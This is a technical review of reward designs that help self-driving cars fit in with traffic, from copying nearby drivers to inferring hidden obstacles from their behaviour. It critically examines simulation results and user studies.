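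The formula also can't compute a sample variance from a single observation, and if two cars move identically, the variance is zero and the penalty becomes infinite. A working version would need a minimum variance, which the published formula doesn't include.

### Four simulated scenarios

Landolfi and Dragan tested the reward in a driving simulator from earlier research, which treats each car as a moving point. They ran each scenario twice from the same starting arrangement of cars, once with an ordinary planner that uses only the original reward and once with a cohesive planner that uses the cohesion-augmented reward. They kept the same settings throughout and wrote no special instructions for any scenario.

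| Scenario | Other drivers | Ordinary planner | Cohesive planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stalled car that the planner can't detect | All swerve around it | Crashes into it | Swerves around it |
| An ambulance approaching in the far left lane | All move to the right lane | Doesn't make way | Moves right |
| Fast traffic | All go slightly over the speed limit | Keeps to the limit | Speeds up, though not quite to the others' speed |
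| A lane that becomes a highway exit | All three cars ahead take the exit | Stays on its route | Takes the exit by mistake |

The results fit the arithmetic above. In fast traffic, for example, the original reward still favours the speed limit, so the car settles slightly below the speed of the traffic.

The ambulance scenario supports the argument for copying best, because the planner makes way without any feature or rule for emergency vehicles.

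Landolfi and Dragan say that the stalled car could equally represent a closed lane or a patch of ice. That seems right for hazard detection, because the planner can't perceive any of the three. But the simulated cars have no tyres and can't skid, so the simulation can't show whether a copied swerve would be safe on or near ice.

They also suggest that the method could have prevented a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck that its perception system had not detected. They say the car would have been safe if it had followed everyone else who was avoiding the truck. This would have worked only if the Tesla had been close enough to observe at least two other drivers avoiding the truck in much the same way.

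The highway exit is the one scenario in which copying fails. Landolfi and Dragan suggest that a more sophisticated choice of $\beta$ might reduce the problem. Lowering $\beta$ everywhere probably wouldn't be enough, because it weakens all copying equally. If the drivers agree as closely at the exit as they do around the stalled car, any value low enough to keep the self-driving car on the highway could also make it hit the stalled car. $\beta$ would have to change with the situation, which would require a way to detect which situation the car is in.

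In these four scenarios, one formula produced several useful kinds of behaviour without separate rules for each. The results can't establish how often the formula would help on a real road, because the researchers chose the scenarios and decided how the other drivers would behave.

### Erratic traffic, shared speed and noise

A car that copied other drivers at random might also have done well in three of the four scenarios, so Landolfi and Dragan tested whether the planner would still copy when there was nothing worth copying. They surrounded the self-driving car with drivers who weaved and changed speed erratically. The car with the cohesion reward took almost the same path as the car without it.

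They then made all these drivers go at the same speed, faster than the self-driving car, but let them keep weaving, so the variance was low for the distance each car covered and high for its direction. The self-driving car sped up without copying anyone's lane changes. This is perhaps the most impressive result in the paper, since it shows the planner separating one shared aspect of driving from everything else the drivers did.

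In the last check, Landolfi and Dragan went back to the stalled car and added random noise to the paths of the swerving drivers. At the two lower noise levels they illustrate, the cohesive car still got around the obstacle. At the third and highest, it crashed because the other drivers' paths varied too much for the planner to detect the swerve. They report that the car could detect the swerve until the noise noticeably changed the other cars' sideways positions.

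The toy planner gives a rough idea of how much noise such a method can tolerate. If the drivers' shifts average 0.30 and noise gives them a standard deviation of $n$, the penalty for going straight is about $0.09/n^2$, while the penalty for swerving is 4.5. Going straight becomes the better plan once $n$ exceeds about 0.14, so the planner fails once the noise is nearly half the size of the swerve.

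Real drivers may well differ by that much. One might start to pull out 60 metres before a stalled car and another at 20 metres, so they would be moving differently at the same spot. They could even pass it on different sides. If two drivers shift left by 0.30 and one shifts right by 0.30, the mean is 0.10 to the left and the variance is 0.12, so the penalty for going straight is only 0.08. A person following them would surely notice that all three had avoided something in the lane, but the formula gives the self-driving car almost no incentive to avoid it too.

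This kind of failure leaves the car no worse off than with the ordinary planner, because the cohesive planner falls back on the original reward when the variance is high. It crashes in the noisy scenario because it still can't detect the stalled car.

### Would people want to ride in it?

Landolfi and Dragan ran two user studies to find out whether people would accept a car that sometimes copies the wrong thing. In the first, participants watched videos of the ordinary and cohesive planners in all four scenarios. The scenarios always appeared in the same order (stalled car, ambulance, speeding, exit), but the researchers varied which planner came first.

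After each scenario, and again at the end, participants rated their agreement with eleven statements. Some were about riding in the car, such as whether they would feel safe, be embarrassed or want to buy it. For others, they imagined driving one of the cars around it. The researchers averaged the ratings of related statements into scales for safety, social comfort, frustration and passenger experience, and treated the last two statements separately. Answers within each scale were consistent enough to average. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency with a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.82 to 0.90.

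Landolfi and Dragan left the stalled car out of the second study because people would naturally prefer a car that avoids a crash. They wanted to know whether people would still choose the cohesive car when its only benefit was more polite driving. They predicted that it would keep its social advantage but lose some of its advantage in perceived safety, and that fewer people would prefer it overall.

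The table gives the results for the ratings participants made at the end. Each F value compares the difference between the two cars with the random variation in the ratings, so a larger value is harder to explain by chance. All the differences favour the cohesive car.

| Measure | First study, F(1,11) | Second study, F(1,11) |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling of safety | 26.61 | 8.32 |
| Social comfort as a passenger | 12.09 | 12.83 |
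| Less frustration | 18.04 | 12.97 |
| Passenger experience | 18.04 | 9.61 |
| Willingness to share the road with the car | 36.94 | 7.06 |
| Less inclination to judge its passengers | 8.29 | 14.08 |

The paper reports all of these as statistically significant. (The identical values for frustration and passenger experience in the first study could be a copying slip. With these degrees of freedom, an F of 26.61 also corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0003, not to one below 0.0001 as printed. Neither makes much difference.)

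The number of participants follows from the numbers in brackets after F. Every participant rated both cars, so the second number should be one less than the number of participants, which gives 12 participants. The analysis of individual scenarios confirms this. In the first study, each person rated two cars in four scenarios, or eight combinations, and $(8-1) \times (12-1)$ equals the 77 in the reported F(1,77).

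In that analysis, the cohesive car had a large overall advantage in perceived safety (F = 43.43), but the advantage depended on the scenario (F(3,77) = 5.66). People felt safer with it in the first three scenarios but not at the exit. The other scales showed a similar pattern.

In the second study, 83% of participants said they would rather ride in the cohesive car, and 91% would rather share the road with it. With 12 participants, these must be 10 and 11 people. The difference is one participant who wanted to ride in the ordinary car but share the road with the cohesive one. Landolfi and Dragan wonder whether this person liked other drivers to follow the rules but also liked the idea of breaking them.

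As the researchers had predicted, the safety advantage shrank in the second study and the social advantage did not. They concluded that their other prediction was wrong because most people still preferred the cohesive car. But they mention only one person in the first study who preferred the ordinary car. If everyone else in that study preferred the cohesive car, the number who did fell from 11 to 10, and a change of one person can't show whether the prediction was right.

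Some comments suggest that participants judged the cars largely by how each video ended. One participant praised the cohesive car's "better handling, acceleration and maneuvering capabilities", although the two cars were mechanically identical. Many people mentioned the ordinary car's crash, but few said much about the wrong exit, even though the instructions had drawn attention to it. In the second study, some participants called the ordinary car "oblivious" or "unaware", and one called the wrong exit a "flaw".

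Twelve people are enough to detect a strong preference. If opinion had been evenly divided, there would have been only about a 2% chance of 10 or more out of 12 choosing to ride in the cohesive car. But twelve people are too few to measure the preference precisely, since 10 out of 12 is compatible with anything from about half to nearly all of the wider population preferring that car.

The choice of videos is a problem that a larger sample wouldn't fix. Copying helped in three of the four scenarios in the first study and two of the three in the second, and the only mistake it caused was a wrong exit. Landolfi and Dragan conclude that people are surprisingly tolerant of the mistakes a cohesive car might make, but the one mistake their participants tolerated was mild. No participant saw the car copy other drivers into a collision, and a video of this would probably have affected the ratings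 as much as the ordinary car's crash did.

The videos also gave each scenario equal weight. On real roads, wrong exits would probably far outnumber the crashes avoided, so the cohesive car would be much more annoying than it appears in the videos.

### From the simulator to the road

Landolfi and Dragan acknowledge that their tests simplify real driving. They used simple dynamics and a short planning horizon, and assumed that the self-driving car observes the other cars perfectly. They write that a version for a real car would need more realistic dynamics, a longer horizon and more attention to safety.

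The assumption of perfect observation is probably the most important. In the stalled-car scenario, the planner can't detect one car but knows exactly where all the others are. This can happen when, for example, a truck blocks the view of the obstacle but not of the drivers swerving around it. But fog or a dirty camera would likely make the measurements of the other cars less accurate too.

Even small errors could matter, because the program measures movement over very short times. Suppose a car changing lane moves sideways at 1 metre per second, or 10 centimetres in a tenth of a second. If each measurement of its position has a typical error of 5 centimetres, the difference between two measurements has a typical error of about 7 centimetres. Three drivers who swerve identically would then seem to have a variance of about 50 square centimetres. The squared distance for going straight is 100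 square centimetres, so the penalty is only about 2, and the toy planner would stay in its lane and crash. Smoothing the measurements over several steps would reduce the error but delay the response.

Landolfi and Dragan list the choice of features as another open problem. A planner with too few features may lack the one that matters, but with enough features, they note, the car will always find something to follow. If there are five features and three groups, and each of the 15 combinations has an independent 5% chance of looking like agreement by coincidence, there is a 54% chance that at least one will. The true figure would differ because real features are not independent (a car that turns usually also moves sideways), but adding features still creates more chances for both real and false agreement.

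Landolfi and Dragan regard the method as temporary because it depends on human drivers, many of whom self-driving cars are supposed to replace. They suggest that self-driving cars might still copy one another when they can't communicate directly, but they mainly hope the method will get the cars onto the road sooner.

### What other researchers have done with it

No one seems to have published an independent replication or road test of the cohesion reward in the eight years since. Researchers could do a modest first test without a self-driving car. They could run the variance calculation on recordings of real traffic, count how often nearby drivers agree closely, and check how often a hazard or local rule explains the agreement.

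Reviews of the field mention the method without adding evidence for it. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the reward lets a car decide what, whom and when to follow "to guarantee safety", but the reward does not guarantee safety, and the car crashed in the original noise test.

A later planner, presented by Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2019) in *Behavior Planning of Autonomous Cars with Social Perception*, borrows part of the idea. They describe the cohesion method as assuming that other drivers are often correct. Their planner estimates the speed of the surrounding traffic and penalises the car for departing from it, but it also treats the legal speed limit as a constraint, so it would not speed in fast traffic as the cohesive car did. They simulated only one scene, in which a car alongside blocks the view of a pedestrian, so they tested neither the cohesion penalty nor their own speed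 matching in fast traffic.

Other researchers have trained cars in social behaviour using recordings of human driving. *Towards Developing Socially Compliant Automated Vehicles* (2025), a review, describes systems that imitate the recorded drivers directly and others that infer the reward behind the drivers' social behaviour. Either kind can learn how people usually behave around an ambulance if the recordings include enough examples. The cohesion reward needs no such examples, but it depends on nearby drivers already making way.

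## Which other reward terms make a car fit in with traffic?

The cohesion-augmented reward makes a car drive like the drivers around it. A car can also fit in by driving the way people typically do, whatever nearby drivers are doing, or by giving some weight to what other road users want.

These aims can conflict. Suppose a self-driving car is in the right-hand lane of a highway where traffic is moving at 25 metres per second, and it is 50 metres, or two seconds, behind the car ahead. Another car is running out of room on the entry ramp and needs to merge into that gap, but nobody has slowed down for it.

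| Aim of the reward term | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Match nearby drivers | Stays at 25 metres per second, because nobody else is slowing |
| Resemble typical human driving | Speeds up briefly until it is about 1.3 seconds behind, the most common gap in one set of recordings |
| Accommodate other drivers | Slows down to make room for the merging car |

Reward terms for fitting in with traffic are fairly rare. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024), which covers software that learns to drive by trial and error, sorts the usual terms into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules, with no category for fitting in. No single approach dominates even among researchers who want cars to be socially acceptable. *Toward developing socially compliant automated vehicles* (Dong, van Arem and Farah, 2025) reviews 68 studies in depth and lists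 14 that use social value orientation, a measure of how much someone cares about other people's outcomes.

### Matching the speed of traffic

Few rewards track the speed of surrounding traffic. Abouelazm and colleagues report that designers often fix the target speed in advance, typically at the speed limit, and ignore traffic density and weather. An exception is the planner by Sun and colleagues, which penalises departures from the traffic's estimated speed.

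*Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tests driving software with a similar measure, on the grounds that staying close to the speed of nearby vehicles reduces the risk of collision. The lowest reasonable speed is a set fraction of the surrounding vehicles' average speed, and the highest is a fixed limit. If the fraction were 0.8 and traffic averaged 20 metres per second, the lowest reasonable speed would be 16 metres per second.

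A reward that uses only the average speed is cruder than the cohesion reward, which also uses the variance. If four cars are driving at 25 metres per second and a reckless fifth driver is doing 45, the average target rises from 25 to 29, a speed at which nobody is driving. With the cohesion reward, the pressure to match these cars would be weak because their speeds have a high variance.

If all five drivers are speeding together, the variance gives no protection, and the outcome depends on how the reward treats the speed limit. None of the work that Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed strictly enforces the limit. Researchers instead penalise speeding by degree, as in this term from *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (2025), which applies only above the limit:

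$$f_{\text{speed}} = -\left(\frac{v - v_{\text{limit}}}{v_{\text{limit}}}\right)^2$$

Small excesses over the speed limit are penalized lightly: before weighting, the penalty is 0.01 for driving 10% over and 0.04 for driving 20% over. If an engineer added a term for matching traffic speed, with the same form and weight, a car in traffic doing 30 metres per second on a road with a limit of 25 would score best at about 27. A hard limit, like the one in Sun and colleagues' planner, would keep the car at or below 25.

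### Resembling typical human driving

A reward can also compare the car with drivers who are not there. Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026), in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, built a simulated car that passengers can ask to drive fast, drive comfortably or stop. Part of its reward depends on $h$, its time gap behind the leader in seconds. Braoui and colleagues took a curve fitted to 1,341 recorded episodes of human car-following, which gives the relative frequency of each gap:

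$$f(h) = \frac{0.914}{h}\,e^{-z^2/2}, \qquad z = \frac{\ln h - 0.4226}{0.4365}$$

Here $z$ is the number of standard deviations between the logarithm of the gap and its average. The car earns three times $f(h)$ in fast mode and one and a half times in comfort mode. In fast mode, the formula gives these rewards:

| Time gap (seconds) | 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.21 | 1.72 | 1.97 | 1.13 | 0.28 |

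The curve measures how common a gap is, which is a poor guide to how safe it is. A half-second gap scores about as badly as a gap of a little over three seconds, although only the shorter one is dangerous. A two-second gap, which many driving instructors recommend, earns only 57% of the maximum. A separate term penalises the car if it would hit the leader within two seconds at current speeds, but that term is zero when both cars are doing the same speed, even if they are half a second apart.

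One bad driver nearby can't change this curve. If somebody cuts in half a second ahead, the car gains reward by dropping back. Chasing a speeding car ahead would lower its reward, because exceeding the limit subtracts 10 points and the gap term adds at most 2. But if most of the recorded drivers shared a bad habit, the car would have that habit on every trip.

In the tests, the car's gaps were longer than human drivers' gaps, averaging 3.0 seconds in fast mode and 6.4 in comfort mode, compared with about 1.7 for the fitted curve. The car's low average speed, about 4.5 metres per second, may explain part of the difference. For example, a car travelling at 1 metre per second, 10 metres behind its leader, has a gap of 10 seconds.

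Braoui and colleagues report no collisions in 25 runs in each mode. They did not compare the car with one driven by another method, and 25 runs without a collision are compatible with a collision rate as high as 11%.

### The virtual leader

Braoui and colleagues had trouble making the car stop at red lights and pedestrian crossings. At first they penalised it for failing to brake within a set distance. The car stopped too early when that distance was long, but when they shortened it, the car learned to escape the penalty and break the rules.

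They solved this with a virtual leader, an imaginary vehicle of zero length that the program places at the stop line when the light is yellow or red, or when it detects a pedestrian. The car then slows down as it would behind a real stationary vehicle. (A version for real roads would need an exception for lights that turn yellow when the car is too close to stop.)

The virtual leader makes the car obey a rule through ordinary car-following, without copying anyone. If the real leader runs a red light, the virtual one stays at the line, so the car should stop. A virtual leader would also help in the situation McNabb and colleagues simulated, in which people followed a friend's car through a turn as a pedestrian stepped out. But the program has to detect the light or the pedestrian first, and Braoui and colleagues tested it in standard simulated traffic, without leaders that run red lights.

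### Giving weight to other drivers' interests

Social value orientation comes from psychology, where researchers represent a person's concern for others as an angle. *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2022) gives the usual formula for a car:

$$R = \cos(\varphi)\, r_{\text{own}} + \sin(\varphi)\, r_{\text{others}}$$

At an angle $\varphi$ of 0°, only the car's own reward counts, at 90° only the others' reward counts, and at 45° the two have equal weight. Negative angles describe competitive drivers, who gain from other people's losses. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026), which applies the angle to congestion at bottlenecks, includes some competitive drivers.

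Early versions of these reward terms differed mainly in whose interests they included. Dong and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Sun and others on courtesy (consideration for another driver) and a 2019 paper by Schwarting and others on social value orientation. In *Altruistic Maneuver Planning for Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-agent Advantage Actor-Critic* (2021), the term $r_{\text{others}}$ adds up scores for the other vehicles, based on measures such as speed and distance travelled. *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (2021) applies the same idea to cars that open a gap for a merging vehicle. *Towards Socially Responsive Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) instead adds a term for the benefit to the whole traffic system, weighted by a "coordination tendency".

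Adding up everyone's interests makes the angle hard to interpret, because the same setting makes the car more self-sacrificing in heavy traffic than on a quiet road. At 45°, for example, ten other vehicles together count ten times as much as the car itself.

Poots (2024), in *RACE-SM*, avoids this by counting only two other vehicles. The car is merging from a ramp, and the two that count are the ones immediately ahead and behind in the lane it wants to join. The scores for the car and for these two neighbours are

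$$U_{\text{car}} = \tfrac{1}{13}V + \tfrac{4}{13}\min(V_{\text{ahead}}-V,\,0)$$

$$U_{\text{others}} = \tfrac{15}{389}G - \tfrac{6}{13}C + \tfrac{8}{13}\min(V - V_{\text{behind}},\,0)$$

where $V$ is the merging car's speed, $G$ is the length of the gap and $C$ is the car's distance from the middle of it. The car therefore does best by merging fast, but no faster than the vehicle ahead. Its neighbours do best if it enters the middle of a large gap without forcing the driver behind to brake. The angle combines the two scores, and a crash costs 20 points.

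Suppose the car can squeeze into a 30-metre gap, 10 metres off centre, travelling at 22 metres per second while the cars on either side of the gap travel at 26. It could instead drop back and enter the middle of a 60-metre gap at 20 metres per second, matching the speed of the cars around it.

| | Squeeze in | Drop back |
|---|---|---|
| Car's own score | 1.69 | 1.54 |
| Neighbours' score | −5.92 | 2.31 |
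| Reward at 0° | 1.69 | 1.54 |
| Reward at 45° | −2.99 | 2.72 |

A purely selfish car squeezes in to gain 0.15 points, even though its neighbours lose more than 8. At a social value orientation of 45°, where the car weighs its neighbours' reward equally with its own, it drops back instead.

Poots trained cars at three angles and tested each in 100 simulated merges. A conflict means that at least one vehicle braked hard.

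| | 0° | 45° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Conflicts | 9% | 2% | 7% |
| Average merging speed (metres per second) | 21.4 | 24.1 | 24.7 |
| Merges well off the centre of the gap | 19% | 6% | 36% |

A difference of one collision means nothing in a sample of this size. The fall in conflicts from nine to two is better evidence that considering others helps, and it fits the claim in *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* that neither extreme is best. Oddly, the car at 90° was off centre most often, although its reward penalised this, and the selfish car merged most slowly, although its reward favoured speed. Some differences may therefore be due to chance variation in training.

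Poots concludes that the method's collision rate matches or beats those of earlier methods, which ranged from 0 to 4.2%. But the earlier methods were tested on different data. Poots's test had no collisions in 100 merges, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, so it was too small to show an improvement on the earlier method with a rate of 0.51%.

*Trust-MARL* (2025) allows a fairer comparison because it tested its merging methods in the same simulated traffic. When all the vehicles were automated and connected, fixed rules led to collisions in 5.2% of merges. The rate was 4% with learning but no cooperation, about 3.2% with game-theoretic rules for reciprocal yielding, and 2.5% with learning and an adaptive level of trust. Cooperation without adaptive trust made cars commit too much or coordinate too little. One collision in 40 merges would still be intolerable on a real road,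 so the figures are useful only for ranking the methods.

Engineers can also protect the road space other drivers are entitled to, without estimating what those drivers want. In *Toward Safety-First Human-Like Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Time-Varying Traffic Flow*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) object to labelling drivers as selfish or altruistic from their behaviour, since a driver may have an urgent reason to hurry. Their reward penalises the self-driving car for entering a rectangle of road in front of any other vehicle. The rectangle's length is based on that vehicle's stopping distance and is shortened in dense traffic.

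In simulation, their car averaged 1.8 intrusions, compared with 5.6 for the best of four alternatives. It also changed lanes less, 1.1 times on average compared with 2.8 for that alternative. That works out to 1.6 intrusions per lane change for their car and between 1.4 and 2.3 for the alternatives. So their car may have intruded less mainly because it changed lanes less, rather than because it intruded less each time it changed lanes.

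### Accommodating a bad driver

A reward that includes other drivers' interests also includes those of bad drivers. In Poots's formula, a car merging at 24 metres per second loses 1.2 points if the driver behind is doing 26, but 6.2 points if that driver is speeding at 34. The merging car therefore has a stronger incentive to speed up or wait for someone who is breaking the law. The protected rectangle has a similar effect. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so a driver who goes twice as fast gets four times as much road.

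Giving way to a speeding car is usually sensible, but it rewards pushy driving. If people learn that self-driving cars always make room, some will presumably force their way in more often. Passengers may also dislike it. Dong and colleagues describe an online study by Joo and Kim in which people rated collision software that minimises total harm as more ethical, but preferred to use software that protects the passenger.

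The simulations barely test this problem. In Poots's tests, a quarter of the drivers in the right-hand lane were uncooperative, but they only failed to make room, and nearly all had a target speed of about 26 metres per second. The surrounding cars in the simulation by Wang and colleagues obeyed the traffic rules.

A partial remedy is to estimate how considerate each driver is. *Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction and Social-Attention Neural Network* (2023) does this with social value orientation, to model whether a highway driver will slow down for a merging car. With such an estimate, a car can avoid relying on a selfish driver to yield, but its designers still have to decide how much that driver's interests should count.

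## Can a car infer why others swerved instead of copying the swerve?

A self-driving car can treat another driver's swerve as imperfect evidence about the road, like a radar reading, instead of copying it. Bayes' rule is the standard way to weigh such evidence. Under this rule, an explanation becomes more probable if it predicts the swerve better than the alternatives do.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that an obstacle is blocking the lane ahead. Drivers swerve 90% of the time when there is an obstacle and 2% of the time when there isn't, perhaps because of a wasp in the car. Out of 10,000 stretches of road, 100 have an obstacle, and the next driver swerves on 90 of them. The next driver also swerves on 198 of the 9,900 clear stretches. So when the self-driving car sees one driver swerve, the chance of an obstacle is 90 out of 288, or about 31%.

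It's easier to add more drivers using odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{obstacle}\mid\text{swerve})}{P(\text{clear}\mid\text{swerve})} = \frac{P(\text{obstacle})}{P(\text{clear})}\times\frac{P(\text{swerve}\mid\text{obstacle})}{P(\text{swerve}\mid\text{clear})}$$

Each swerve multiplies the odds of an obstacle by 0.90/0.02, or 45. Each driver who goes straight multiplies them by 0.10/0.98, or about a tenth.

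| What the car observes | Chance of an obstacle |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1% |
| One driver swerves | 31% |
| Two drivers swerve | 95% |
| One driver swerves and the next goes straight on | 4% |
| One driver goes straight on | 0.1% |

The 95% assumes that the two drivers judged the road independently, and it would be lower if the second had copied the first.

The toy planner from the start of this reference deducts 100 points for a collision and 4.5 for a swerve, so it should swerve whenever the chance of an obstacle exceeds 4.5%. One driver's swerve is enough to raise the chance above that threshold, whereas the cohesion reward needs at least two drivers to swerve. If the planner deducts 2 points for slowing down, and slowing down gives the car time to stop, that is better than swerving.

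The results depend heavily on the assumption that 2% of drivers swerve when there is no obstacle. On a road full of potholes, that figure might be 10%. One swerve would then raise the chance of an obstacle to only 8%, and two would raise it to 45%. Much of the research is about how to learn such numbers from data.

### A driver's behaviour and a hidden pedestrian

Afolabi, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues (2017), in *People as Sensors*, applied Bayes' rule to pedestrian crossings. In their scene, a human driver approaches a crossing in one lane, and the self-driving car follows in the other. The human's car blocks the view of anyone stepping out. The method divides the hidden area into a grid of cells, each either occupied or empty, and calculates for each cell

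$$P(\text{occupied}\mid\text{action}) = \frac{P(\text{action}\mid\text{occupied})\;P(\text{occupied})}{P(\text{action})}$$

where the action is what the human driver has just done. The result is an occupancy grid, a map that gives each cell a probability of containing something.

To learn how people act when a cell is occupied, Afolabi and colleagues had five people drive in a simulator for about an hour each, which produced 1,440 approaches to a crossing. In half of them, a pedestrian appeared from behind a bus stop and either walked straight out, waited for the car to slow, or stood still. A clustering program sorted the driving into ten typical actions, using the distance to the crossing and the last half-second of speed and acceleration. The researchers used a fifth of the data to count how often each action occurred when each cell was occupied.

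They compared the resulting maps with those from a standard method that ignores what the driver does. The score measures how much a map differs from the true one, so lower is better.

| | Start of approach | Middle | End | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard map | 1.863 | 1.071 | 0.377 | 1.085 |
| Map using the driver's actions | 0.218 | 0.068 | 0.289 | 0.169 |

The improvement is large, but the standard method is easy to beat because it has no information about the hidden area. The gap is widest at the start, when the driver has had little time to react to anything, so some of the gain may come from learning when and where the simulated pedestrians tend to appear. The researchers also asked the drivers to hold a steady 10 to 15 miles per hour, which left them few reasons to slow down except a pedestrian, whereas drivers in everyday traffic slow down for many reasons.

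A second test used 346 short video clips of real traffic. The method assigned a probability to each possible position of a hidden pedestrian, and the researchers checked the probability it gave the true position. Treating all positions as equally likely would give the true position a probability of 0.064.

| What the driver was doing | Probability given to the true position |
|---|---|
| Moving fast | 0.002 |
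| Moving slowly | 0.027 |
| Accelerating | 0.067 |
| Braking | 0.080 |
| Stopped | 0.257 |

A stopped car made the pedestrian's true position four times as probable. Braking would give an earlier warning, but it raised the probability by only a quarter. When the driver was moving at a steady speed, the method did worse than treating all positions as equally likely. Afolabi and colleagues say that steady driving reveals little without more context and that the data had few examples of it. The test scored the method only on the positions of real pedestrians, so it can't show how often the method would infer a pedestrian who wasn't there.

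### From a belief to a braking decision

Afolabi and colleagues produced a map but didn't connect it to a planner. Sun and colleagues did, in the planner that also matches the speed of traffic. They replaced the counted frequencies with a model of the driver as someone who usually picks the cheapest action. The car updates its belief about a possible state of the road $x$ after seeing the driver take action $u$:

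$$b(x\mid u) \propto b(x)\,P(u\mid x), \qquad P(u\mid x)\propto e^{-Q(x,u)}$$

Here $b(x)$ is the car's belief before the observation, and $Q(x,u)$ is the lowest total cost the driver can achieve after taking that action. Sun and colleagues propose using inverse reinforcement learning to learn the costs from human driving.

Suppose that with a pedestrian in the road, the driver's penalty is 1 point for braking and 5 for carrying on. On an empty road, the penalty is 3 for braking and 0 for carrying on. The formula then gives a 98% chance that the driver brakes if there is a pedestrian and a 5% chance if the road is empty. If the car initially puts the probability of a pedestrian at 10% and then sees the driver brake, that probability rises to 70%.

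The planner scores each plan by its average cost over these beliefs. It also requires every plan to keep clear of the pedestrian, but ignores the pedestrian completely if the belief is below a small threshold.

Sun and colleagues simulated their crossing scene with and without a pedestrian. When there was a pedestrian, an aggressive planner that ignored the hidden area braked hard once the pedestrian came into view, but too late to yield. The new planner prepared to stop as soon as the human driver slowed. When there was no pedestrian, a conservative planner that assumed there was one slowed down unnecessarily, while the new planner kept going because the human driver did. These are single illustrative runs, so they don't give a collision rate.

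The second case worries me less as a matter of efficiency than of safety.

The formula treats a driver's apparent beliefs as evidence of what is there. In the same example, seeing a driver carry on lowers the estimated chance of a pedestrian from 10% to 0.2%. But if one driver in ten is looking at a phone and would carry on regardless, the chance falls only to 1.3%. A planner that ignores pedestrians when their estimated chance is below 1% would ignore this one in the first case but not in the second.

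Sun and colleagues also suggest using other drivers' confidence at junctions. In one example, parked vehicles block the self-driving car's view as it waits to turn right. Other cars are turning left without stopping, so any approaching traffic is probably still far away. As at the parked truck, the gap those cars used may have closed by the time the self-driving car moves.

### Several drivers and several possible scenes

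A driver who holds a steady speed could be on an open road or in a line of moving traffic. A single map can't show these possibilities separately. *Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors* (Itkina, Mun and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that can, and that also combines evidence from several drivers.

First, a neural network takes one second of a driver's movement and assigns a probability to each of 100 classes. Each class has its own occupancy grid, covering a 20-by-30-metre area ahead of the driver. For a driver at steady speed, the two most likely grids typically show an empty lane and a lane with traffic.

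The program then merges the drivers' grids into the self-driving car's own map, but only in cells that the car's sensors can't see. The program uses evidential theory, a method for combining uncertain reports that keeps "no information" separate from "conflicting information". For each cell, it reserves 5% of a driver's evidence for "don't know" and divides the rest between "occupied" and "empty".

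If two drivers' grids each give a cell an 80% chance of being occupied, the merged figure is about 92%. If one gives 80% and the other 20%, the result is 50%, the same as for a cell nobody has reported on. The method can distinguish conflicting reports from no reports while it combines the evidence, but it loses that distinction when it converts the result to an ordinary probability. The combination rule also treats the drivers as independent.

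Itkina and colleagues tested the method on recordings from a busy junction without traffic lights. They chose vehicles in the recordings to stand in for the self-driving car, including 578 in the test set, and calculated what was visible from each. One baseline was Afolabi and colleagues' method, extended to several drivers. The other grouped movements with a statistical mixture model, which also allowed it to return several possible grids. The table shows how often each method classified hidden cells correctly.

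| | Extended Afolabi method | Mixture model | Itkina and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hidden cells | 68.2% | 66.3% | 72.2% |
| Empty cells | 68.0% | 66.0% | 72.2% |
| Occupied cells | 83.4% | 83.8% | 66.0% |

The new method has the best overall accuracy but misses about a third of the occupied cells, twice as many as the baselines. Missing an occupied cell is the more dangerous kind of mistake for a car about to turn into traffic. Itkina and colleagues explain that the older methods tend to classify these areas as occupied.

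Overall accuracy is a poor measure here. Judging by the figures, only about 1 or 2% of the hidden cells were occupied, so a program that called every cell empty would be right about 98% of the time. Itkina and colleagues also compared the layout of the maps, and their method did slightly better than both baselines on that measure. The method's accuracy rises to 77.4% when scored on the best of its three most likely maps, but a car on the road wouldn't know which of the three was best.

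The individual scenes are easier to interpret. In one, a driver waiting to turn left blocks the view of oncoming traffic. While the driver waits, the method marks the hidden road as occupied, and a car is passing there. When the driver starts to turn, the method marks the road as clear. The program runs 56 times a second, compared with 10 for a typical perception system, so it is fast enough to use.

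### Avoiding an obstacle or heading for an exit

None of these three systems accounts for where the other driver wants to go, which is what matters at the highway exit. In the Bayesian example, three swerves would make an obstacle 99.9% likely. But suppose the map shows an exit, and 30% of drivers in this lane normally take it. A move to the right then multiplies the odds of an obstacle by 0.90/0.30, or 3, instead of 45. After three moves, the chance of an obstacle is only 21%. The car can slow down, stay on its route, and see whether the others return to the lane or continue up the ramp.

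Hanna, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Goal Recognition in the Presence of Occluded Factors for Autonomous Vehicles*, infer a driver's goal and any hidden obstacle together. For each combination of goal and obstacle, their program plans the best route the driver could have taken. It then compares that route's cost, $c^{\star}$, with the cost $c^{+}$ of what the driver has actually done plus the best way to finish:

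$$L = e^{\beta(c^{\star}-c^{+})}$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how efficient drivers are assumed to be. Changing lanes and then changing back is inefficient on an empty road, so the likelihood $L$ is low. If a stopped vehicle is in the way, the same movement is efficient and $L$ is high.

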